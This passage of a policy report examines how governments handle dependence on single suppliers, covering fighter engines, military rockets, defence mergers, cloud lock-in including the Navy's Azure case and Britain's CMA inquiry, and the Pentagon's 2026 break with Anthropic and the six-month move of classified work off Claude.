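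One such benefit was protection against a single fault grounding every aircraft. The F135 is derived from the engine in the F-22, another American fighter, so Sullivan warned that almost the entire fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one contractor. Supporters of cancellation replied that Congress already accepted this risk for most aircraft and for the F-35's airframe.

Congress restored money for the F136 in every budget from fiscal 2007 to 2010, against the wishes of Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. It also required the Pentagon by law to spend enough each year to develop both engines. Many members argued sincerely for competition, and GAO's numbers supported their case. But the programme also gave the contractors work. When it ended, their spokesman counted more than $200 million of F136 hardware at 17 facilities. It is hard to say how much local interest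 mattered, though it would help explain why the Pentagon could not stop paying for a second supplier when it wanted to.

Congress stopped funding the programme in fiscal 2011, and the Pentagon terminated it on 25 April that year. A month later the House of Representatives was still trying to preserve the engines and tooling and to let the contractor continue at its own expense. GE and Rolls-Royce funded the work themselves until they abandoned it on 2 December 2011. By then the government had spent well over $2 billion on the F136 without holding the competition whose savings were supposed to repay that money.

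### Two rockets, one seller

The modern market for military launches began in August 1994, when President Clinton signed a policy that made the Pentagon responsible for developing cheaper and more reliable rockets. Boeing and Lockheed Martin each built one. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses into a partnership, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The government still had two kinds of rocket, so a technical fault in one would not ground the other, but it had only one firm to bargain with.

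SpaceX, which had built its Falcon 9 rocket for NASA and commercial customers, broke this monopoly. In 2014 it sued the Air Force for placing a large order with ULA without competition, and the Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for military launches the following year.

The government now deliberately divides its most demanding military launches among several firms. In April 2025 it signed contracts worth $13.7 billion with three firms for about 54 missions, as Daleo reported. The U.S. Space Force expected to give seven missions to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, starting in the second year. It expected to split the rest over five years, with about 60 per cent going to SpaceX and 19 missions, or about 40 per cent, going to ULA.

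The early orders give a rough idea of what it costs to keep a second supplier. In the first round, SpaceX won seven launches for $845.8 million and ULA won two for $427.6 million, according to Space4Peace's *SpaceX lands majority of U.S. national security launches*. In the next, SpaceX won five for $714 million and ULA won two for $428 million, according to GovConWire. Across both rounds, the average price per launch was about $130 million for SpaceX and $214 million for ULA. If that gap held for all 19 of ULA's planned missions, the government would pay about $1.6 billion more than if SpaceX flew them at its average price so far.

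Part of that gap may reflect harder missions. SpaceX's price might also rise if ULA disappeared. SpaceX and ULA are due to fly 47 missions between them, which would cost about $7.7 billion at these prices. Using SpaceX for all 47 would cost the same if it raised its price by 26 per cent, to $164 million a launch. So on price alone, keeping ULA is worth the money only if SpaceX would otherwise raise its price by at least that much.

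The better argument for a second supplier is that rockets fail. In February 2026 a booster nozzle failed on ULA's new rocket, Vulcan. The rocket still reached orbit, but the Space Force stopped putting military payloads on Vulcan. SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reports that in October the Space Force moved six of ULA's launches to SpaceX. The contracts allow such trades, and ULA will receive later missions in exchange, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026).

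Vulcan flew again on 15 November with 40 of Amazon's internet satellites and failed to reach orbit. It was ULA's first lost mission, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* (2026). Blue Origin could not replace it, because its New Glenn rocket had suffered an anomaly during an engine test in May and, as of October, only SpaceX and ULA had rockets certified for the most sensitive missions, according to The Vanguard USA's *ULA sets Nov. 13 Vulcan return to flight with Amazon Leo* (2026). With Vulcan out of service, the Pentagon could rely on only one of the three firms it had contracts with.

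The Space Force's arrangements nevertheless provided the backup that overlapping supply is meant to provide. SpaceX had a certified rocket and spare capacity, and the contracts allowed a swap without a new tender. The Space Force also did not cancel ULA's orders, which would have protected its immediate schedule but harmed its second supplier. For now, though, it cannot threaten to replace SpaceX.

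NASA had a similar experience with astronauts. In 2014 it hired two companies to carry crews to the International Space Station, with contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing, which had the longer history, and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried astronauts in June 2024 and had thruster faults and helium leaks on the way. NASA brought it back without its crew, and the two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. If NASA had chosen only Boeing in 2014, it would have had no American alternative, but even with two contracts it had only one dependable capsule.

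The Space Force has also tried to bring in more competitors for less demanding launches. Space Systems Command's *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers* reports that seven companies are now eligible. In the summer of 2026, however, SpaceX won two orders for 18 of these launches, worth $1.6 billion, according to Defense Daily's *$1.6 Billion In NSSL Phase 3, Lane 1 Task Orders*. Most of the seven companies have so far only been approved to bid.

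### From 51 contractors to five

The number of major aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by February 2022, according to a Pentagon report published that month. The Pentagon's own summary, Lopez's *DOD Report*, adds that three sources supplied 90 per cent of its missiles. *The State of the Base* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, reproduces the report's counts by type of weapon.

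| Suppliers of | 1990 | 2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Surface warships | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| Tanks and other tracked vehicles | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Expendable launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 63% |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The total depends on which firms count as major contractors. Clark (2022), in *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts 15 before the mergers, but also counts five after them. The number of suppliers for each type of weapon matters more to a buyer, because an army that needs tanks can't buy them from a shipbuilder.

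In 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told 20 to 25 defence industry leaders at a dinner that the shrinking budget could not support all their companies. He urged them to merge and offered to reimburse some restructuring costs, a policy that critics called "payoffs for layoffs". The dinner became known as the Last Supper, and people often blame it for the state of the industry.

Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, thinks the Pentagon's encouragement of mergers gets too much of the blame for the industry's consolidation. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors had already fallen from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987, while the defence budget was booming. Foreign competition, debt and falling commercial orders had made many of the survivors dependent on the Pentagon, so they were vulnerable when defence spending fell. Research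 she cites found that defence mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked defence spending. She concedes that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up consolidation and helped some mergers escape antitrust challenges they deserved.

The two claims are compatible. Many of these firms would have merged or left the business anyway, but an administration that wanted to keep several suppliers of each weapon would have had to resist the mergers and pay for the extra capacity. Perry instead offered public money to support the mergers.

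### What the mergers did to contracts and prices

The best test of this consolidation's effects is Carril and Duggan (2020), *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*. They studied 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from 1985 to 2001, when the top five contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 to 31.3 per cent. They focused on four big mergers, each of which affected some of the 97 product markets much more than others. Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would mislead, because a firm may dominate a market by being better.

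When Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, the guided-missile market became noticeably more concentrated, because Lockheed had about 22 per cent of it and Martin Marietta about 5 per cent. The merger changed very little in the market for guns and similar weapons, where Martin Marietta had 21 per cent and Lockheed almost nothing. Carril and Duggan measured concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares, so a merger between two firms with 10 per cent each raises the index by 0.2² − 0.1² − 0.1² = 0.02.

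They estimate that such a merger raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. They also estimate that it moved about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price contracts, where the supplier bears any overrun, to cost-plus contracts, where the government does. That is a large change, since cost-plus contracts made up only about 15 per cent of spending in the average market. As a check, they looked at markets that would have become more concentrated if the Justice Department had not blocked a proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998. Those markets showed no comparable loss of competition.

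Surprisingly, Carril and Duggan found no evidence that consolidation raised costs. Spending fell in the markets that the mergers concentrated most, and officials modified fewer contracts after signing them. In 194 large weapons programmes, costs rose no faster for contractors that had merged than for those that had not. Their preferred explanation is that a contractor would be foolish to exploit such a large customer, which will be buying again next year. Lockheed Martin, for example, made about 70 per cent of its revenue from the US government.

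Prices may still have risen. Spending combines price and quantity, and the contract data contain no unit prices, so the Pentagon may have paid more per unit and bought less. The estimate for large programmes is also imprecise. With the fullest set of controls, total cost rises by an estimated 2 per cent or so, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of about 13. That range includes a rise of 10 to 12 per cent, which is about the saving that would have paid for the F-35's second engine. Carril and Duggan also could not measure whether quality suffered, or whether having fewer and larger contractors made regulatory capture more likely.

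Clark defends consolidation on other grounds, arguing that larger, more diversified firms can survive swings in defence budgets, so a merger may keep a supplier in business that would otherwise leave. Requiring competition can also cause delays. The Army cancelled a contest for a new fighting vehicle because only one company had entered, which set the programme back by at least two to three years. But another of her examples favours competition. In 2009 the Army reopened a contract for trucks, and the winner reportedly bid 33 per cent below the previous price.

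Her account of missile motors shows how a merger can remove a competitor in a different market. In 2018 the government let Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, one of two major makers of solid rocket motors. Boeing had been relying on Orbital ATK for its bid to build a new nuclear missile, and reportedly withdrew partly because of the purchase, leaving Northrop as the only bidder. Clark thinks that having one bidder probably saved the Air Force at least a year and hundreds of millions of dollars in development, but leaves open what it will cost later. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying the other motor maker, Aerojet Rocketdyne, and Lockheed dropped the deal. A frontier developer that owned the cloud its rivals ran on would be in a position like Northrop's.

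The Pentagon's 2022 report promised closer scrutiny of mergers and more help for small businesses. Wiley Rein's lawyers thought such help could not realistically turn a small business into a major systems supplier. The second Trump administration has emphasised changing how the Pentagon buys, beginning with a March 2025 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Its 2026 memorandum on AI favours buying from several vendors. Mullins supports reform but doubts that faster buying will be enough. She argues that, because barriers to entry are high, the government must actively manage the sector if it wants competition to last, and that it has lost many of the skilled officials it would need.

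### Who paid for the second supplier

In these cases, a second supplier survived when someone paid for it. The Air Force paid for GE's fighter engine and accepted a more expensive first order, and foreign customers later helped sustain both engine makers. SpaceX had NASA and commercial customers before it had military ones. The F136 had no customer except the F-35 programme, so it ended when Congress stopped funding it.

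Ammunition is an older example of the same problem. In 1955 the head of Army ordnance warned that private firms would not maintain idle plants because doing so was unprofitable. The Army still sold or closed many of its own plants. By 1965 it had 26 of its 40 plants left, and only eight were running. The ammunition shortages of the Korean War recurred in Vietnam. Mullins observes that neither fixed-price nor cost-plus contracts require suppliers to keep spare capacity, so suppliers have a strong incentive to get rid of it.

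Keeping a second supplier is easier in AI in one respect, because frontier developers have other customers to keep them in business. But those customers also leave a government with less of the buying power that may have restrained defence contractors after the 1990s mergers, and the government would still have to pay for a standby model. Such spending is hard to defend in a budget. During the F-35 dispute, General James Cartwright, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the price of the alternate engine would buy 100 more Predator drones.

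## Did having several cloud providers free governments from dependence on any of them?

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers, storage and software over the internet, is a closer parallel to AI than missiles or rockets are. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services mainly to private customers, so rivals are always available. But a government that has built its systems on one provider for several years may find it hard to move to another.

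### From one contract to four

In 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $10 billion, known as JEDI, to provide cloud computing across the armed forces. Amazon challenged the award in court, alleging that President Trump's hostility to the company had influenced it. The Pentagon reviewed the bids again and in September 2020 reaffirmed that Microsoft offered the best value, according to the defence publisher Janes. But the lawsuit continued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. Its successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*. The Pentagon therefore ended up with four suppliers at least partly because choosing one had led another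 to sue.

A place on JWCC lets a firm compete for orders but guarantees it only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. Fierce Network could not establish which firm was getting the most work. In *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, the procurement-data company Sweetspot has since published an undated, unofficial tally of the money the Pentagon had committed so far.

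| Provider | Money committed | Share | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

The squares of these shares, which Carril and Duggan also added up for defence markets, total about 0.39. Four equal firms would give 0.25 and two would give 0.5, so the contract is about as concentrated as a market with two and a half equal firms. The final split could differ, because the amounts behind these shares are only about a quarter of the more than $3 billion in orders that a Pentagon official described to DefenseScoop. Amazon and Microsoft may also lead because of the quality of their services. Still, some orders attract no competition. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists Amazon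 as the only bidder for a JWCC order worth $398 million over two and a half years.

The Pentagon is preparing a replacement for JWCC, partly because other Pentagon cloud contracts gave users access to outside software sellers and JWCC did not, an official told MeriTalk. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) reports that the new version will have one part for the biggest cloud companies and another for smaller suppliers.

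### How lock-in builds up

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that barriers to switching cloud providers reinforce one another as a customer's use of a cloud grows.

Suppose a tax office moves its records to a cloud provider. It could rent bare machines and run its own database on them, which it could later move fairly easily. But the provider also offers a ready-made database and handles the backups and updates, so the office's programmers choose that. Each provider's database works a little differently, and the programmers write their code to fit. They also use the provider's system for controlling which staff and programs may open which files, and write code to fit that too. Each choice saves work at the time, but after a few years hundreds of programs may need changes before they can run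 anywhere else.

The provider may also charge for data that leaves its cloud, known as an egress fee. Suppose the tax office holds 2 million gigabytes and the fee is 5 pence a gigabyte. Moving everything out would cost £100,000 once. But if the office ran its service on two clouds and copied 200,000 gigabytes a day between them, it would pay £10,000 a day, or £3.65 million a year. In this example the fee does little to stop the office leaving, but it makes it expensive to keep a working replacement, which overlapping supply requires. The CMA found that egress fees are highest, relative to total spending, for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data.

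Discounts can have a similar effect. Suppose the office uses £10 million of services a year and gets 15 per cent off for committing to that amount, so it pays £8.5 million. If it moves a fifth of the work to a rival and loses the whole discount, the remaining work costs £8 million. The office has saved only £500,000, so it benefits financially only if the rival charges less than that for £2 million worth of work. Real agreements seem to be milder. The CMA found that they influence where customers put their work but do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals can profitably compete against them.

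Software licences are a more serious obstacle. Many organisations depend on Microsoft's Windows Server and its database program, SQL Server. Microsoft also owns Azure, one of the two largest clouds. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge Amazon and Google more for some of this software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers who already have licences cannot use them on those rivals' clouds. A tax office that runs on Microsoft software might therefore find Azure cheaper even if a rival's computers cost less.

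The office's staff learn one provider's tools, and the CMA found that these skills do not transfer well to another cloud. Retraining adds to the cost of switching, and the staff who would judge a rival's offer know that rival less well than their current provider.

### The Navy system that could not leave Azure

Naval Sea Systems Command, which engineers the US Navy's ships and submarines, faced these barriers under a deadline. In 2021, a small company, G2 Ops, won a competition to provide the command's cloud services, which ran on Microsoft's Azure. Negotiations over the final year broke down, so the command had to find a new arrangement. In April 2025, it asked the three JWCC firms other than Microsoft whether they could take over.

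All three declined, saying they could not support the full system as it stood or could not do so in time, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025). The command concluded that with any other provider "the government would need to re-engineer the solution from the ground up". It gave Microsoft a three-year order without competition and acknowledged the risk of lock-in. The problem was partly one of time, since the extension of the old arrangement ran only until 11 November and the command could not rebuild by then. It could have chosen a more portable design in 2021 or started preparing earlier.

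The command used an Azure service for running containers, which package a program with everything it needs so that it can run on different machines. But the service was Microsoft's own version of the technology, and the command now plans to adopt open versions. That should make the programs easier to move, though the system also uses Microsoft's database, its monitoring tools and its store for passwords and encryption keys.

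Amazon also received an order from the command without competition. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026) puts Amazon's order at $76 million and Microsoft's at $65 million. G2 Ops protested against both, arguing that it was entitled to the follow-on contract because the work depended on technology it had developed under a small-business programme. GAO rejected the complaint about Microsoft in *G2 Ops, Inc* and denied or dismissed the one about Amazon in a companion ruling, *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026). The command had two large cloud suppliers and four firms on its contract, but had held no competition for either order. This looks like divided supply, in which having Amazon doesn't help a system that runs only on Azure.

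### Britain's investigation

The CMA wanted to know whether this was a general problem. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. In the market for basic computing, storage and networking, Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 per cent of sales across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon also appeared to be the largest cloud providers to the British public sector.

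Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider each year, so fewer than one in twenty would move during a five-year contract. Large customers more often use several clouds, but they generally still spend most of their money with one. A low switching rate does not prove that competition is weak, since a credible threat to leave can be enough to restrain providers. Stronger evidence of weak competition is that Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which effective competition should have eroded. The CMA did not estimate how much customers overpay, but it calculated that if prices were 5 per cent too high, British customers would be losing about £500 million a year.

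In its final decision in July 2025, the inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that allows the regulator to impose rules on a company. It called its recommendations the only effective way to deal with all the problems it had found. In March 2026, the board instead accepted voluntary steps from both firms and postponed deciding whether to designate their clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

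Amazon and Microsoft promised to let British customers take their data out for free for at least 180 days when they switch, even if they are moving only one service. Customers who use several clouds would pay no more than the cost of the transfer. The two companies also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. These promises mostly address the cost of moving data. The board found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so in May it opened an investigation into the company's business software instead.

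On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software, which about 20 million people in Britain use every month. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Designation would let the CMA act on how Microsoft licenses its software for rival clouds, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), a note by the London law firm Macfarlanes. The CMA also reported that Amazon and Microsoft had abolished transfer fees for departing customers and begun connecting their data centres to Google's. But barriers remained, especially in the systems that control access to files and programs. The CMA began collecting evidence on these barriers in November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). More than a year after the inquiry ended, customers can leave more cheaply, but the CMA has not yet shown that more customers are leaving.

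### Microsoft's free upgrades

Suppliers can also create lock-in by giving away products and services. After Russian hackers broke into several US agencies in the SolarWinds attack, President Biden asked technology companies in 2021 to help improve the government's security. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the company also gave agencies up to a year of free access to the advanced security tools in its most expensive licence, the G5, and sent consultants to install them.

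Many agencies had been using the cheaper G3 licence and had resisted upgrading for years because they already bought some of the same security tools from other firms. Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company expected few customers to undo the installation once the free period ended. All the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every military branch, began paying for the G5 when they renewed in 2022 and 2023, and many civilian agencies upgraded too. ProPublica gives no total for these bills, but the G5's retail price was nearly 60 per cent above the G3's. Any discounts, and any savings from dropping other products, would have reduced the increase.

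Microsoft's sales teams encouraged agencies to drop other vendors, a strategy they called "take-out". Karan Sondhi, a former salesperson, estimated that an upgrade could typically displace half a dozen vendors or more. Sondhi now works for Trellix, a competitor that lost federal business, and most of the other sources for this account were anonymous. Criticism also came from two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, who told the Pentagon in 2024 that a multi-vendor approach would be cheaper and more secure.

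Microsoft replied that it had acted on an urgent request from the government, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer at the time, also said that his department chose the product because "we knew it worked". The administration had asked for help, and agencies did get better protection against attacks. It is hard to judge whether the upgrades were worth the later price, because agencies were comparing an installed product with rivals they would have had to install from scratch. ProPublica warned in a 2026 follow-up that the one-dollar AI offers could lead to the same result.

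The salespeople expected the upgrades to increase use of Azure, because customers would then buy other products that ran on it. So while the Pentagon was opening its cloud contract to four firms, its military branches were becoming more dependent on one of them through their office software.

### Competition between resellers

In April 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began a five-year agreement for Microsoft software worth about $4.65 billion. A reseller, Dell Federal Systems, won the contract over one other bidder, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Veterans Affairs inks 5-year $4.7B Microsoft Enterprise Agreement*. Because the agreement was for Microsoft's products, the bidders could compete only over who would sell them and on what terms, which did not affect Microsoft's own position. If the department uses the agreement in full, it will spend an average of $930 million a year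 on it. The department's total spending on software licences is over $1 billion a year, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Improving Software Licensing Management* (2025).

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed a similar agreement with Dell for Microsoft licences and cloud subscriptions, worth roughly $9.7 billion, as MeriTalk reported. That is more than the $9 billion ceiling that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share under JWCC, although the two figures cover different things, since much of the Dell agreement is for ordinary office software. Still, a department can make cloud providers compete and also commit, under a separate agreement, to software that makes one provider's cloud cheaper to use.

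Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists about AI in public services for *Fault Lines*. One described a similar dependence among British councils, saying they were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who might not act on requests for changes in good time. Lyu and colleagues put Microsoft's contracts at over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times those of Palantir, the second-largest supplier. These figures probably include central government and the health service as well as councils, because Palantir's largest public British contract is with the National Health Service.

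### What the providers say

The providers argue that their size benefits customers. The CMA agreed that larger clouds have lower average costs, and customers told it they valued the quality and innovation they received. Microsoft and Amazon both rejected its 2025 findings. In City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*, Microsoft says the market has never been so dynamic, with record investment, and Amazon warns that regulatory uncertainty could make Britain an outlier. Google, which stands to gain from restrictions on Microsoft's licensing, welcomed the decision. After the October update, a Microsoft spokesperson said in The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* that the CMA had acknowledged that Microsoft's cloud position did not justify designation. That goes further than the CMA's own position, since the regulator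 has kept a full investigation under review.

Microsoft argues that one integrated product closes security gaps that a mix of separate tools leaves open. This is plausible, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the shared product can reach many agencies at once. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials, and a federal review board blamed the breach on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

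The price cuts are real but temporary. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced large discounts on Microsoft products. According to GSA (2025), agencies had until September 2026 to sign up, some products would stay cheaper for up to 36 months, and one would be free for up to a year. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the Dell agreement would save $422 million a year by merging separate budgets. Those savings come from buying more from one company through one contract, so they are not evidence that having several suppliers lowers prices.

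### Which gains were real?

Having four providers has mainly helped the Pentagon when it starts something new. All four can bid, and the average order now takes 45 working days to award. An official told AFCEA that the providers built versions of their clouds for classified work that had not existed in the commercial market. An office dissatisfied with one cloud can put its next system on another without a new tender. Amazon and Microsoft also have reason to bid competitively for new systems, because winning one is likely to bring years of further business.

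Other claimed gains are weaker. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced one central order with each of the four JWCC firms, and listed stronger competition, volume discounts and protection against disruption among the benefits. Volume discounts depend on the size of each order, so spreading work among four firms makes them harder to get. Pooling demand across the armed forces does give the Pentagon more bargaining power with each provider, as Jack Wilmer, a former Pentagon technology official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force's $1.4B 'Cloud One' Contract*, but it could do so with one provider or with four. Using four clouds limits the damage from an outage at one, but it protects a particular system only if that system can run on a second cloud.

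The right to switch providers had little practical effect once a system was in use. The Navy command could not move to any of the three other approved firms, and British customers rarely use their legal right to switch. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the military should rebuild its own technical expertise and accept the cost. They point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform developed with public money, and licenses it back to the armed forces. While it still has several bidders, an agency with its own engineers could at least require a design that can be moved to another provider.

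AI may also make old systems easier to move. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering needed to switch clouds, at least to some degree, and both Amazon and Microsoft have released tools to automate parts of the work. A rebuild that the Navy found impossible in 2025 might therefore become affordable. But the agency would still have to test the new system and get it through security approval. Rewriting the code also would not change what Microsoft charges to run Windows on a rival's cloud.

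## What did the Pentagon's break with Anthropic show?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four frontier developers, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, to develop AI tools for military missions, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Only Anthropic's Claude was working on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out the following winter, the Pentagon had contracts with three rivals, but none could immediately take over the most sensitive work.

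### A dispute over two bans

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest record of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through contractors' platforms. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these bans as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

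In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the armed forces and their contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

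Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

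Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for classified systems. This happened on the eve of the war with Iran, in which the military kept using Claude.

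Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, although Michael had just written the risk assessment that justified the ban. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

By May, eight companies had signed agreements covering all lawful uses, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. They were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle mainly sell cloud services or chips, so the Pentagon had gained fewer than eight alternatives to Claude.

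### How long the switch took

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline passed on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Palantir's Maven targeting platform had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work in a little over six months, during a war, but missed its deadline. A court order in March had suspended some of the bans, which may have made the deadline less pressing.

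The 90 per cent figure is an estimate by Michael, the official responsible for the policy, who did not explain what he was counting. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the press reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, when the work had barely begun. Michael's estimate is better evidence of how much had moved. It is still unclear whether the replacement is adequate, because neither he nor Toh and Mullins cite a test of the models on the same classified tasks.

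Michael based his view of quality on what he had heard from users. He said that people working on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified information, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. Claude had never been on that portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million people, and that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Because the portal is unclassified, its users' experience is weak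 evidence about the classified systems that had relied on Claude.

Claude Mythos was harder to replace. Anthropic announced the model in April, a month after the designation, and at first gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. Amodei discussed it with White House officials that month, and Lin's order cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". On 20 November, when a television interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered that it did not do so for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer left open whether the Pentagon still used Claude for other purposes.

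In the earlier bargaining example, a three-month delay was enough to stop a strong rival from affecting the incumbent's price. The Pentagon needed more than twice as long to replace Anthropic. Its July 2025 contracts gave it a replacement, but they did not keep a second model running on classified networks in the meantime.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military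 operation.

Anthropic answered that it had no access to a model once it was installed. The installed copy does not change, Anthropic cannot see what users type into it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before accepting it. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

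The Pentagon did not back down. A week later, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration divided over the company, with the Pentagon and the Commerce Secretary at odds.

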